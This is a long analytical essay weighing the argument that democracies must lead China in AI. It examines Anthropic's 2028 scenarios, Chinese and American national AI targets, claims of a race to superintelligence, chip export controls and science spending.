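# The Case That Democracies Must Lead in AI, and Its Critics

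## What it means to say that democracies must lead in AI

The democratic lead argument is that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states in artificial intelligence, because whoever leads will shape how people use the technology and how governments control it. Most people who make the argument are thinking of the United States and its allies on one side and China, which the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) governs, on the other. They usually mean a lead in frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, though many also count chips, military use and sales abroad.

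In Washington, politicians from both parties make the argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it from 2017 through two administrations. Joe Biden's officials used it to justify restricting China's access to advanced chips, and Donald Trump's kept the rivalry but reversed much of the policy. The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". In Congress, the Republicans Brian Mast and Jim Banks warned in June 2026 that China was eroding the American lead (Quaggin 2026, *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*). The Democratic senator John Hickenlooper said in an interview that he wants American frontier AI to be "the best in the world" (Gioino 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*).

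AI companies make the same case. Google's *Responsible AI*, from February 2025, says "We believe democracies should lead in AI development". A month later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, urged the White House to help American AI "built on democratic principles" prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had already proposed an entente strategy in 2024, in which a coalition of democracies would gain an AI advantage and offer its benefits to states that join. According to Just Security, three think tanks (the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Center for a New American Security and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology) want the United States to stay at the forefront of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. They fear that developing countries will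 otherwise adopt Chinese models with "authoritarian values".

The critics disagree about what is wrong with the case. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, objects to the phrase "arms race" because AI is a software tool and nobody has settled how to measure who is ahead. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, called the belief that China would press on if America slowed down "complete BS". In the state-run magazine Beijing Review, Liang (2026), in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, asks whether the United States and China can compete without their rivalry hardening into domination, a position one would expect from a country subject to American restrictions. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts much of the case, including that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what counts as a lead,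 in which capabilities, by how much, and for how long.

### The argument step by step

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. AI will shift power between states.
2. China seeks the lead in AI and could gain it.
3. An authoritarian lead would do grave harm.
4. A democratic lead would prevent that harm and leave room for safety.
5. So democracies should build a lead and defend it.

The first premise depends heavily on how quickly AI affects national power. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the fullest recent statement of the argument, holds that a government with a newly capable model could put it into military use "in weeks, not years". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied in his newsletter. His piece, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, points out that electricity took decades to change armed forces, and did so mostly through communications,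 transport and logistics. If AI follows that pattern, its effect on national power may be ten or more years away, and the long-run disadvantages of cutting China off, such as a Chinese chip industry that no longer needs American parts, start to outweigh the short-run gains.

Ding's evidence is about how fast organisations absorb a technology, so it still applies even if the models themselves improve very fast. It is weaker if AI does much of the absorbing. He concedes that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, could break the historical pattern. In response, he cites an OpenAI team of three engineers who built a product without writing code by hand and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up after the AI, but one small team's early experience is weak evidence.

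The second premise makes claims about both intent and ability. As evidence of intent, advocates often cite a leadership target, which is a government's stated aim to reach a given rank or level in AI, often by a given year. China's State Council set one in 2017, with the goal of China becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. But leading can mean different things. Transformer notes that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI blueprint, never mentions artificial general intelligence or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through existing industries.

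Dictators need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would remove this limit on repression at home, and that a state well ahead in AI could also overpower other countries. Only the second danger requires a lead. A government can repress its own citizens with models a year behind the best, and Amodei himself worries that equally strong rivals could each do so indefinitely. A democratic lead therefore does not by itself protect anyone living under the CCP.

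The fourth premise concerns the safety margin, the part of a lead that the leader could use for testing and safeguards before a rival overtakes it. Anthropic expects that in a close contest, companies would release models sooner and governments would hesitate to regulate. Ding doubts that a large American lead necessarily produces safer outcomes. The premise also holds only if the leader uses the margin for safety rather than to get further ahead.

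### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic published its paper on 14 May 2026, while Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating chip exports. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* calls the timing "no coincidence".

The paper starts with compute, meaning the specialised chips and processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Democracies have far more of it than China, partly because of export controls, which legally limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to named countries or firms. Yet at the time of writing Anthropic put American models only "several months" or more ahead. It attributes this small lead partly to real talent in Chinese labs and otherwise to two workarounds. Labs smuggle in restricted chips or use them remotely in foreign data centres, and they practise distillation,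 which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. The Decoder reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

In the first scenario, the United States closes both routes. By 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the gap is growing. Most of the world economy runs on American AI. The lead attracts allies and scientific talent. The larger coalition widens the market and sets the norms, and Washington gains leverage to bring Beijing into agreements on AI governance.

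In the second scenario, the routes stay open and Washington loosens its chip controls. Chinese models trail by a few months, but China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces. Its hackers get deeper into critical infrastructure abroad. Huawei and Alibaba data centres, running cheaper models on older chips, spread through poorer countries and give Beijing influence there.

In this second scenario, China is slightly behind in frontier models, much as it was when the paper appeared. The announcement that accompanied the paper mentions Chinese firms "even overtaking America", but the detailed scenario does not go that far. Anthropic is warning against something close to the existing gap continuing while AI becomes far more powerful. That makes the warning more plausible as a forecast. It also makes "staying ahead" a much more demanding goal than the phrase suggests, because a lead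 of a few months counts as failure.

Ding fairly objects that the paper offers only these two futures. The paper has no scenario in which the gap stays narrow and the two governments still agree on safety rules, or in which America wins a commanding lead and uses it badly.

### Four fronts and no finish line

Anthropic's paper divides the competition into four fronts. Intelligence is about which countries develop the most capable models. Domestic adoption is about how well a country works AI into its businesses and public services, and global distribution is about whose chips and models the world economy runs on. Resilience is about keeping a country politically stable through the economic upheaval, but the paper doesn't develop this front.

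The company ranks intelligence first but says China could make up for weaker models with faster adoption and cheap exports. Ding thinks this gets China wrong. Chinese businesses, for example, use cloud computing at half the American rate, although China has strong cloud companies. Whoever is right, a country can be ahead on one front and behind on another, so the claim that a country "leads in AI" is unclear unless the speaker names the front.

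Anthropic also cautions against the word "race", though elsewhere in the paper it describes the competition as largely "a race for compute". The word suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, whereas the company expects a continuing contest for advantage. The democratic lead argument therefore doesn't depend on race framing, the habit of describing AI development as a contest between countries that one side will win. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticizes that framing, arguing that neither country can achieve true dominance in technology, and a supporter of a democratic lead could fully agree.

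The argument that the AI race has a finish line rests on recursive self-improvement. Amodei fears that the leader's AI could build better AI, so that followers never catch up, and he wants to be sure that no authoritarian country reaches that point first. If he is right, a temporary lead at the right moment could become permanent. But if improvement meets bottlenecks that money and time can clear, followers will keep catching up and the race will be less urgent. Much of the disagreement over whether this is an emergency or an ordinary long rivalry is about which of these outcomes to expect.

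Another objection is that talk of a race helps create one. In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) compared how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model startled Washington in January 2025. Officials used claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cited the results as proof of the race. DeepSeek had trained on chips that Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules. American officials saw its success as a reason for tighter controls, while Chinese state media saw it as proof that controls fail. Because the study examines how people talk, it can show this cycle but can't rule out a real rivalry.

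### Three conclusions that people merge

"Build a lead and defend it" can mean building AI faster, denying rivals the inputs they need to build it, or governing it better. Speakers switch between these meanings, though the premises of the argument support some more strongly than others.

The *AI Action Plan* leans towards the first, since two of its three pillars are accelerating innovation and building infrastructure. Anthropic's requests lean towards the second. The company asks the government to close the gaps in chip controls, to punish and deter distillation, and to promote American AI abroad. None of these three requests is for a rule on the safety of American models, and the paper presents better governance mainly as something a lead would make possible.

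Others put governance first. Gioino reports that Hickenlooper compared AI with nuclear weapons and aircraft, which governments regulate, and wondered whether the country needs "recursive learning, unlimited". Members of both parties warned at a Senate hearing in June 2026 that America could lose its edge unless it strengthened safeguards, according to IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026). That September, Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. The technology critic Tristan Harris told GZERO Media that America beat China to social media and came out weaker, so the real contest is over "who's better at applying and governing it".

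These aims can conflict. Building faster adds little to a lead if rivals can distil each new model soon after its release. Denying rivals inputs can widen a lead without faster development at home. That could allow for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Someone can therefore consistently support both strict chip controls and slower development at American labs.

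### Who gains from the argument

Anthropic sells access to frontier models, and the measures it requests would help it sell more. The company filed to list its shares in October 2026. Zhou (2026) notes in *The China Clause* that Anthropic warns investors in the filing that distillation could let competitors launch cheaper products, and that stricter Western regulation could help rivals elsewhere. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan. On that reading, Anthropic intends to pursue the same process that its chief executive wants to keep from China. Export restrictions can also hurt Anthropic, though. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed them on two of the company's own models, and Anthropic suspended all customer access until the government relented.

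Chip sellers have the opposite incentive. Nvidia, whose chips train most frontier models, loses Chinese sales to export controls, which it has called "misguided". It says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, also preferred China running its AI on American chips to China learning to make its own. Amodei compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. Nvidia and Anthropic both say they are defending America's lead, and each favors the policy that suits its revenue. Either could still be right, but this is a reason to check their factual claims against sources with less at stake. Such sources can be hard to find. Transformer, which is sharply critical of the race story, discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic and also financed think tanks that promoted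 chip controls.

### What "democratic" and "authoritarian" cover

"Democratic" and "authoritarian" describe how a country chooses its rulers and what limits them. You can infer little about its AI policy from them. The United States was a democracy both before and after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. The European Union has a comprehensive AI law, while Congress had yet to agree on meaningful safeguards by September 2026. That month, Senator Mark Warner argued in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety without losing race* (2026) that the country could have both safety and the lead. Authoritarian countries differ just as much. China has frontier labs, North Korea has no significant AI industry, and some other undemocratic states host large data centres for companies from democracies. Products also cross between the two groups.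 Perplexity, an American start-up, offers its subscribers a Chinese model.

"Democracies" can also mean mainly the United States. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, every frontier lab is there, and Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands matter chiefly for the chip industry. Being a democracy doesn't guarantee good conduct either. Amodei ranks the actors he fears might use AI to seize power, and puts democracies with advanced AI second, behind only the CCP, because AI tools need so few operators that a government could use them to get around the safeguards that normally restrain its army and intelligence services. He would still arm democracies with AI for every defensive use "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

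## Leadership targets in national AI strategies, and what they show about intent

Advocates who say that China wants to lead in AI usually start with a plan from 2017. On the podcast Computer Says Maybe, the host introduced a guest who would explain "how this all started with one policy document in 2017". Beijing has set newer targets since then, and Washington has set several too. These targets are fairly good evidence of what each government wants, but much weaker evidence that the two are racing toward the same goal.

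### What Beijing set out to do

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released the New Generation AI Development Plan on 20 July 2017. Under the plan, Chinese AI was to match that of the most advanced countries by 2020. By 2025, China was to make major breakthroughs in basic theory and bring some technologies and applications up to a world-leading level. The best-known goal is that by 2030 China's theories, technologies and applications should reach "world-leading levels", "making China the world's primary AI innovation center", as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) puts it.

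The State Council also wanted the size of the core AI industry to pass 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030, with related industries at 1 trillion, 5 trillion and 10 trillion. At the exchange rate of the time, 1 trillion yuan was a little under $150 billion. The 2030 target for the core industry now looks modest. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Kyle Chan, 2026) puts the planned spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion for 2026 alone, although investment and industry size are different measures. China could also reach the target without having a single model at the frontier.

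The State Council's 2030 goal is usually quoted without its context. The Council also admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It wanted initial ethical norms by 2020, initial AI laws and a capacity to assess AI security by 2025, and a more complete body of law by 2030. It cited an ageing population and a slowing economy as reasons for pursuing AI.

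The State Council also called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted a "first-mover advantage" for China. It expected AI to strengthen national defence, with civilian and military researchers sharing results. These passages are evidence against the claim that China had no thought of competing until Americans brought it up. But the goals don't include superintelligence, or a lead so large that nobody could ever close it.

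In August 2025 the State Council followed up with its opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative, an instruction to ministries and provincial governments that sets goals for the use of AI. According to CSET's English translation, *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), China aims to integrate AI with six fields by 2027: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. It also wants new smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. By 2035 China should have fully entered a "smart society".

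It would be hard to prove that China had missed the 70% goal. The State Council didn't specify 70% of what, and its examples of smart devices include AI phones, connected cars and wearables, so a few years of strong phone sales would help a lot in meeting the goal. In the translation, China is also to "take the lead" in integrating AI with the six fields by 2027. This may only mean that these six fields should go before the rest of the economy, though it sounds like an aim to beat other countries.

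The opinions never mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but they call for breakthroughs in very large computing clusters and for research into several different model designs. The South China Morning Post concluded that the directive "stops short of pursuing artificial general intelligence", but that its emphasis on foundational capabilities showed an ambition well beyond immediate applications. That seems right, because a government interested only in applications such as hospital chatbots would have less need for such large clusters.

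According to Transformer, the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026 and running to 2030, says the government intends to "explore development paths" for general AI. The Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and sounds less dramatic than "AGI" does in California. The plan is more forceful elsewhere. Chan reports that it calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American-led export controls, above all in semiconductors, and makes robotics a major priority. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) adds that the plan centralises control over where companies build data centres.

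So Beijing chose its strongest language for chips, where American controls hurt it most, and its most tentative for general AI.

### America's targets, and some from its allies

American documents set more ambitious goals but fewer measurable ones. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, published its final report in March 2021. The commissioners proposed a spending target for research. They also wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, and the country to stay two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. These targets are specific enough that someone could later check whether the government had met them.

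Trump's order of 23 January 2025 was vaguer. It set a national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", without defining dominance or setting a date for it, and gave officials 180 days to write a plan. The result was the *AI Action Plan*, whose full title begins with "Winning the Race". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the plan's statement that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". The closest the plan comes to defining winning is its claim that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. Sacks, then Trump's adviser, similarly judged winning by whether "the world runs on the American technology stack".

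In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. Congress didn't have to follow this advice, so it isn't a national target, but none of the three Chinese documents contains anything as direct.

Other democracies have set leadership targets. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (April 2025) aims to make the European Union a global leader in AI and to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The British government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (January 2025) aims to make the country an "AI maker" and to expand publicly controlled compute twentyfold by 2030. In 2024, South Korea's government set a goal of making the country one of the world's top three AI powers by 2027.

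| Document | Year | Target | Deadline | What would count as meeting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: New Generation AI Development Plan | 2017 | World-leading level in theory, technology and applications | 2030 | Core industry above 1 trillion yuan and related industries above 10 trillion; no test of "world-leading" |
| China: "AI Plus" opinions | 2025 | AI throughout the economy and society | 2027, 2030, 2035 | Smart devices and agents above 70% penetration in 2027 and 90% in 2030; nothing measurable for 2035 |
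| China: 15th Five-Year Plan | 2026 | Explore paths to general AI; break through chip controls | 2030 | For general AI, almost any research would do; for chips, a supply that controls cannot cut off |
| US: National Security Commission on AI, final report | 2021 | "AI-ready" forces and agencies; two generations ahead of China in chips | 2025 for readiness | A comparison of chip generations; readiness is a judgement |
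| US: order on AI dominance | 2025 | Sustain and enhance "global AI dominance" | None, except 180 days to write a plan | Delivery of the plan; no test of dominance |
| US: *AI Action Plan* | 2025 | Win the race, with allies | None | No clear test; the largest AI ecosystem comes nearest |
| EU: *AI Continent Action Plan* | 2025 | Become a global leader in AI | Five to seven years for data centres | Three times the data-centre capacity |
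| UK: *AI Opportunities Action Plan* | 2025 | Be an "AI maker" | 2030 for compute | Twenty times the public compute |
| South Korea: national AI strategy | 2024 | Become one of the top three AI powers | 2027 | Third place or better, in a ranking of somebody's choosing |

Several of these governments want to lead in AI, but most of them can measure only other things, such as industry size, phone sales or data centres. They can therefore declare success freely, and their rivals can interpret the target as they like.

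### How the 2030 goal reached Washington

The 2030 goal changed as it moved from Chinese officials to American lobbyists, a little at each step.

Two words in the Chinese text affect how its leadership targets read in English. The first is *zongti*, "overall", which qualifies "world-leading". China Justice Observer's *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a summary on a legal website, keeps the qualifier and says Chinese AI will "generally be world-leading". DigiChina's translation leaves it out. The second is *zhuyao*, which can mean "main" or "major". Because Chinese has no articles, a translator has to choose between "the world's primary AI innovation center", which claims a unique position, and something like "a major world centre for AI innovation", which doesn't.

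Within days of the plan's release, a Bloomberg story published in Business Standard as *China bets big on artificial intelligence* (2017) reported that policy makers "want to be global leaders". That is a fair summary, and the plural "leaders" allows for other countries to lead too. Seven months later, Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, called the goal "attention-grabbing" but pointed out that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily well before the government set any targets, and that the bureaucracy was only then "lurching into motion". On their account, the state was partly catching up with its own private sector, which is hard to reconcile with a master plan.

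Transformer describes a sponsored article in The Atlantic in which the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS said the United States was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history", on the scale of the space race or larger. By 2021 the National Security Commission was warning that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to surpass the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade. That timeline roughly matches the Chinese plan, but the commission wrote about China overtaking a particular country, while the State Council had written about reaching a level.

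In March 2025 OpenAI wrote to the White House about the coming *AI Action Plan*. It warned that America's AI sector was approaching AGI while the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and in the same sentence contrasted democratic AI with "CCP-built" AI. OpenAI gave no source there for the date, which almost certainly comes from China's 2017 plan. Two months later its chief executive, Sam Altman, testified in the Senate. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the Republican Ted Cruz said at the hearing that "America has to beat China in the AI race", the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

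OpenAI's letter mentions China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and brings it into every proposal. The company used the rivalry to ask for faster data centre construction, more government use of AI, and looser copyright limits on training data. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum single out the copyright request as an example of a company invoking a race for AGI to oppose a specific rule.

By this point, the retelling has dropped most of China's plan, including its economic motives, its timetable for AI laws and its frank list of Chinese weaknesses, all of which would have made it less frightening. It has also added AGI. The plan's goal was to reach a world-leading level, which several countries can do at once, as several universities can. The retelling changes that goal to overtaking the United States. Only one country can be ahead, so the new wording makes any Chinese success an American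 loss.

I would call this exaggeration and not invention, if a single word had to cover it.

China wants to be among the very top countries in AI, and its government described AI as a field of international competition before the American lobbying began. A careful advocate could make this point without using the word "overtake".

### What a target can show

A State Council plan is decent evidence of what China's leadership cares about, because ministries and provinces are accountable for carrying it out and it affects funding and careers. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the journalist Derek Thompson that AI is now "far and away the technology they care the most about". In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) put the same questions to a dozen specialists. They disagree about a good deal, but none of the answers he prints suggests that Beijing is indifferent to AI.

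A leadership target is not enough to show hostile intent. South Korea has set a target for its rank in AI, with an earlier deadline than China's. The target is arguably more ambitious for a country of its size, yet hardly anyone in Washington treats it as a threat. An advocate of a democratic lead would reasonably reply that South Korea is a democracy and an ally, whereas China is neither and has territorial claims on its neighbours. In that case, the alarm comes from what China's government is like and what it might do with AI, and China's target adds little except a date.

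The 2017 plan is much better evidence for some kinds of intent. The State Council wanted AI that could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner", and called the technology irreplaceable for maintaining social stability. These passages describe how the government hopes to watch its population. Lobbyists give this aim far less attention than the 2030 goal, perhaps because an American lead would do little to prevent such surveillance.

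### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The version of the AI race that most alarms people is narrower than a contest for leadership. In this version, China is trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, before the United States does, and would use it to dominate the world permanently. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, calls this "the most dangerous fiction". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

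He argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that few people in China tell the strong form of the story. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reproduces passages in which he accepts that AI might at some point let the leader hold its advantage indefinitely. His claim is about who believes that countries are already competing for that kind of advantage.

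According to a New Yorker report that Transformer recounts, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to match it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024, the commission advising Congress proposed that America start its own such project.

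Rendall and colleagues add evidence from how governments behave. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China doesn't appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first. They also point out that Washington has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed it was in a race for permanent world dominance would presumably not allow those sales.

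Showing who tells a story and who profits from it doesn't show that the story is false. These criticisms are also less independent of one another than they look, since Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the paper behind Transformer's article, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his work too.

Chan reaches a similar view from Chinese industry and policy, and argues that China is running several races at once. Testifying to the House committee on competition with the CCP in April 2026, he said that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will improve manufacturing, health care, research and government, and that AGI is not their goal.

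Chinese laboratories favour efficient designs that switch on only part of a model for each piece of text, and they compress models by storing their numbers less precisely. Both methods let them do more with fewer chips. American laboratories use these methods too, but Chan finds them more central to Chinese research, largely out of necessity.

Another race is for adoption. Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, and Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. A third race is to put AI into physical machines. The robot maker Unitree said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and Chinese carmakers are trying humanoids on their assembly lines.

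Chan describes the pattern convincingly, although China may not be winning all of these races. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that surveys comparing adoption in the two countries contradict one another, depending on who asks and what they count. Inferring China's motive from the pattern is harder. Chan himself attributes it partly to a shortage of chips and capital. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. A country that badly wanted superintelligence but couldn't get the chips would also work on efficiency, give its models away to win users, and build on its strength in manufacturing. Export controls prevent the obvious test, which is to see what China would do with all the compute it wanted.

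The Chinese government's behaviour is partial evidence of its intent. Transformer reports no concerted move by the government to centralise compute, which a serious state-led push for AGI would need. Under the Five-Year Plan, the government controls where companies build data centres, but that is very different from pooling their chips to train one enormous model. If Beijing started pooling chips this way, it would be much stronger evidence of a race than any target.

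### The evidence on the other side

Some Chinese laboratories, however, appear to be pursuing AGI. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, expressed a commitment to building it at a closed investor meeting in May 2026. Thompson sees this and the growing number of Chinese papers on AI that could govern its own improvement as signs that the old certainty about China's lack of interest is weakening. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told him that DeepSeek and Moonshot both state AGI as their goal, and that other Chinese laboratories discuss recursive self-improvement on earnings calls. Chorzempa calls himself "an outlier" for taking these statements as seriously as he does.

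Chinese and American laboratories may mean different things by AGI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab writes that Chinese researchers tend to expect it to come slowly, through robots and feedback from the physical world, while Americans expect sudden, explosive progress in software. She suspects that each side imagines the future that suits what it already has. That is a good reason for Americans to doubt their own picture of China, and equally a reason to doubt that China's present vision would stay the same if it received a large supply of chips.

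State investment is the other commonly cited evidence of intent. Amadori and colleagues count a 1-trillion-yuan government investment in AI and robotics among the signs that Beijing is taking an interest. Chan describes a $138 billion national venture capital fund, which is about the same amount and may well be the same money. He calls robotics a key target of the fund, so it shouldn't be treated as a budget for superintelligence.

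A country can also pursue deployment and frontier research together, and Diana Choyleva (2026) argues in *China is betting on spreading AI* that China is showing it can. Osaji thinks Beijing is promoting cheap, open-weight models abroad because it has realised that having the best model may not bring dominance. If he is right, China is competing for leadership after all, by trying to get other countries to use its models.

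There is good evidence, both in its own documents and in where it directs effort, that China's government wants to be at or near the top in AI. As of late 2026, there is very little direct evidence that it is racing to superintelligence in order to dominate the world, although some Chinese companies would like to build something close to superintelligence. Critics who refute this second claim have not refuted the first, and the argument for a democratic lead needs only the first. Without the second claim, the argument is somewhat less urgent, because a contest over exports and factories has no point after which the loser can never recover.

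The American government looks similar under the same test. American AI companies say they are building superintelligence, but Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". An analyst in Beijing would see a race to superintelligence if they judged America by its laboratories, but an export drive if they judged it by Sacks's remarks.

### Does talk of a race create one?

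Sheehan accepts that the United States and China face a real prisoner's dilemma, in which each would be better off if both held back but neither dares to go first. But he doubts that crossing some threshold would give either of them permanent control. According to the feedback claim, which goes further, Americans are helping to bring about the race they describe. Ó hÉigeartaigh warns of a self-fulfilling prophecy, and Rendall and colleagues think that China "may feel compelled" to race if the story takes hold. Liu and Widder traced the cycle in public talk, but whether it changes what China does is more important.

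Chips provide the best evidence because China's behavior can be compared before and after US restrictions. Chan identifies two shocks: the first Trump administration's measures against Huawei and against sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the Biden administration's controls of 2022 and 2023. Chinese leaders responded by making self-sufficiency a priority across the whole supply chain, an effort that Chan, who rarely uses such language, calls "Manhattan Project-like". Nvidia held at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips had nearly 41% of it.

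China's ambition predates the American controls. It had planned since 2014 to become a global leader in every major part of the chip industry by 2030, and in 2017 the State Council listed high-end chips among the country's weaknesses. American policy seems to have made a slow industrial programme urgent. China is racing for independence from American suppliers, which is different from racing to build superintelligence, although anyone trying to build superintelligence would need the chips this programme is meant to produce.

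The language of a national strategy can also do damage. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released the *AI Action Plan*. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single secondhand remark, but it describes how talk of a race could become self-fulfilling, by weakening the people in Beijing who would rather go slowly. Amadori and colleagues also cite reports that Chinese AI leaders have been warned against travelling to the United States, in case authorities there detain them or press them for secrets. Those warnings will make it harder for researchers in each country to find out what their counterparts are really doing.

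Paul Triolo, one of the four translators of the 2017 plan, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the most important factor may be whether one government believes the other is ahead. He fears that if Beijing thought American companies were close to building AGI with chips from Taiwan, it might act against Taiwan when it otherwise would not have. This is a hypothetical scenario, and he has no evidence that Chinese leaders are considering it. He thinks they know about the American theory of decisive advantage but probably haven't worked through its implications.

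The feedback claim is weakest where it attributes Chinese laboratories' growing interest in AGI to American talk of a race. The interest did grow during that talk, but AI was also improving very quickly, which would have tempted ambitious engineers anywhere. Chorzempa says the Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work in alignment and security. If that is right, they are copying OpenAI and Anthropic, and would probably have done so even if American politicians had never talked about China.

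The American and Chinese governments have cited each other's AI efforts for about a decade, usually with some basis in fact. China's State Council justified its 2017 plan by observing that "the world's major developed countries" were already treating AI as a major strategy for competitiveness and security. Barack Obama's White House had published a national research strategy for AI nine months earlier, so the cycle predates 2017.

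Some advocates would like to keep the policies and drop the slogans. That might help the people in China who are arguing for guardrails, and America would lose almost nothing. It would make much less difference on chips, because the shock Chan describes came from the chip controls themselves, which Beijing would have noticed whatever Washington called them.

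## Science budgets as evidence in the argument

A budget looks like firmer evidence than a leadership target because the government has to find the money. People who argue for a democratic lead cite growth in China's research spending as a threat, and they treat their own government's research spending as a sign of how seriously it takes the contest.

In March 2026, the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that collects research statistics, released figures showing that China had passed the United States in total research spending in 2024 (OECD, 2026). Ostertag (2026), in *China Overtakes the United States in R&D Investment*, presented this as a matter of competitiveness. In November, Senate Republicans used the rivalry between the two countries to defend science funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of their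 spending bill, justifies $8.8 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, as a way to keep the country at the forefront of AI and other fields.

Hourihan's *It's Official*, which announced that China had overtaken America, appeared on the website of the Association of American Universities, whose members depend heavily on federal grants and so have a stake in the comparison. The numbers come from the OECD, so there is no reason to think universities distorted them, but the universities' stake is a reason to ask why the comparison gets so much attention.

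### What China spends

China's central government plans to spend 426.42 billion yuan (about $62 billion) on science and technology in 2026. That is 10% more than the year before, while total central spending grows by 5.5%, according to Wang's *Sci-tech spending to rise 10% this year* (2026). Spending on basic research rises by 16.3%, according to Asia Society's *Xi focuses on long-term strength, defense budget increases, and technological self-reliance*.

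People also cite a much larger figure, China's total research spending, which includes spending by companies, universities and every level of government. It passed 3.92 trillion yuan in 2025, which Xinhua's *China hits record R&D spending, unveils innovation push through 2030* (2026) puts at $569 billion, or 2.8% of the economy. The total grew by about 10% a year from 2020 to 2025, according to Science and Technology Daily's *China's Capacity for Sci-tech Innovation Greatly Enhanced* (2026). That was well above the target in the five-year plan for that period, which was growth of more than 7% a year.

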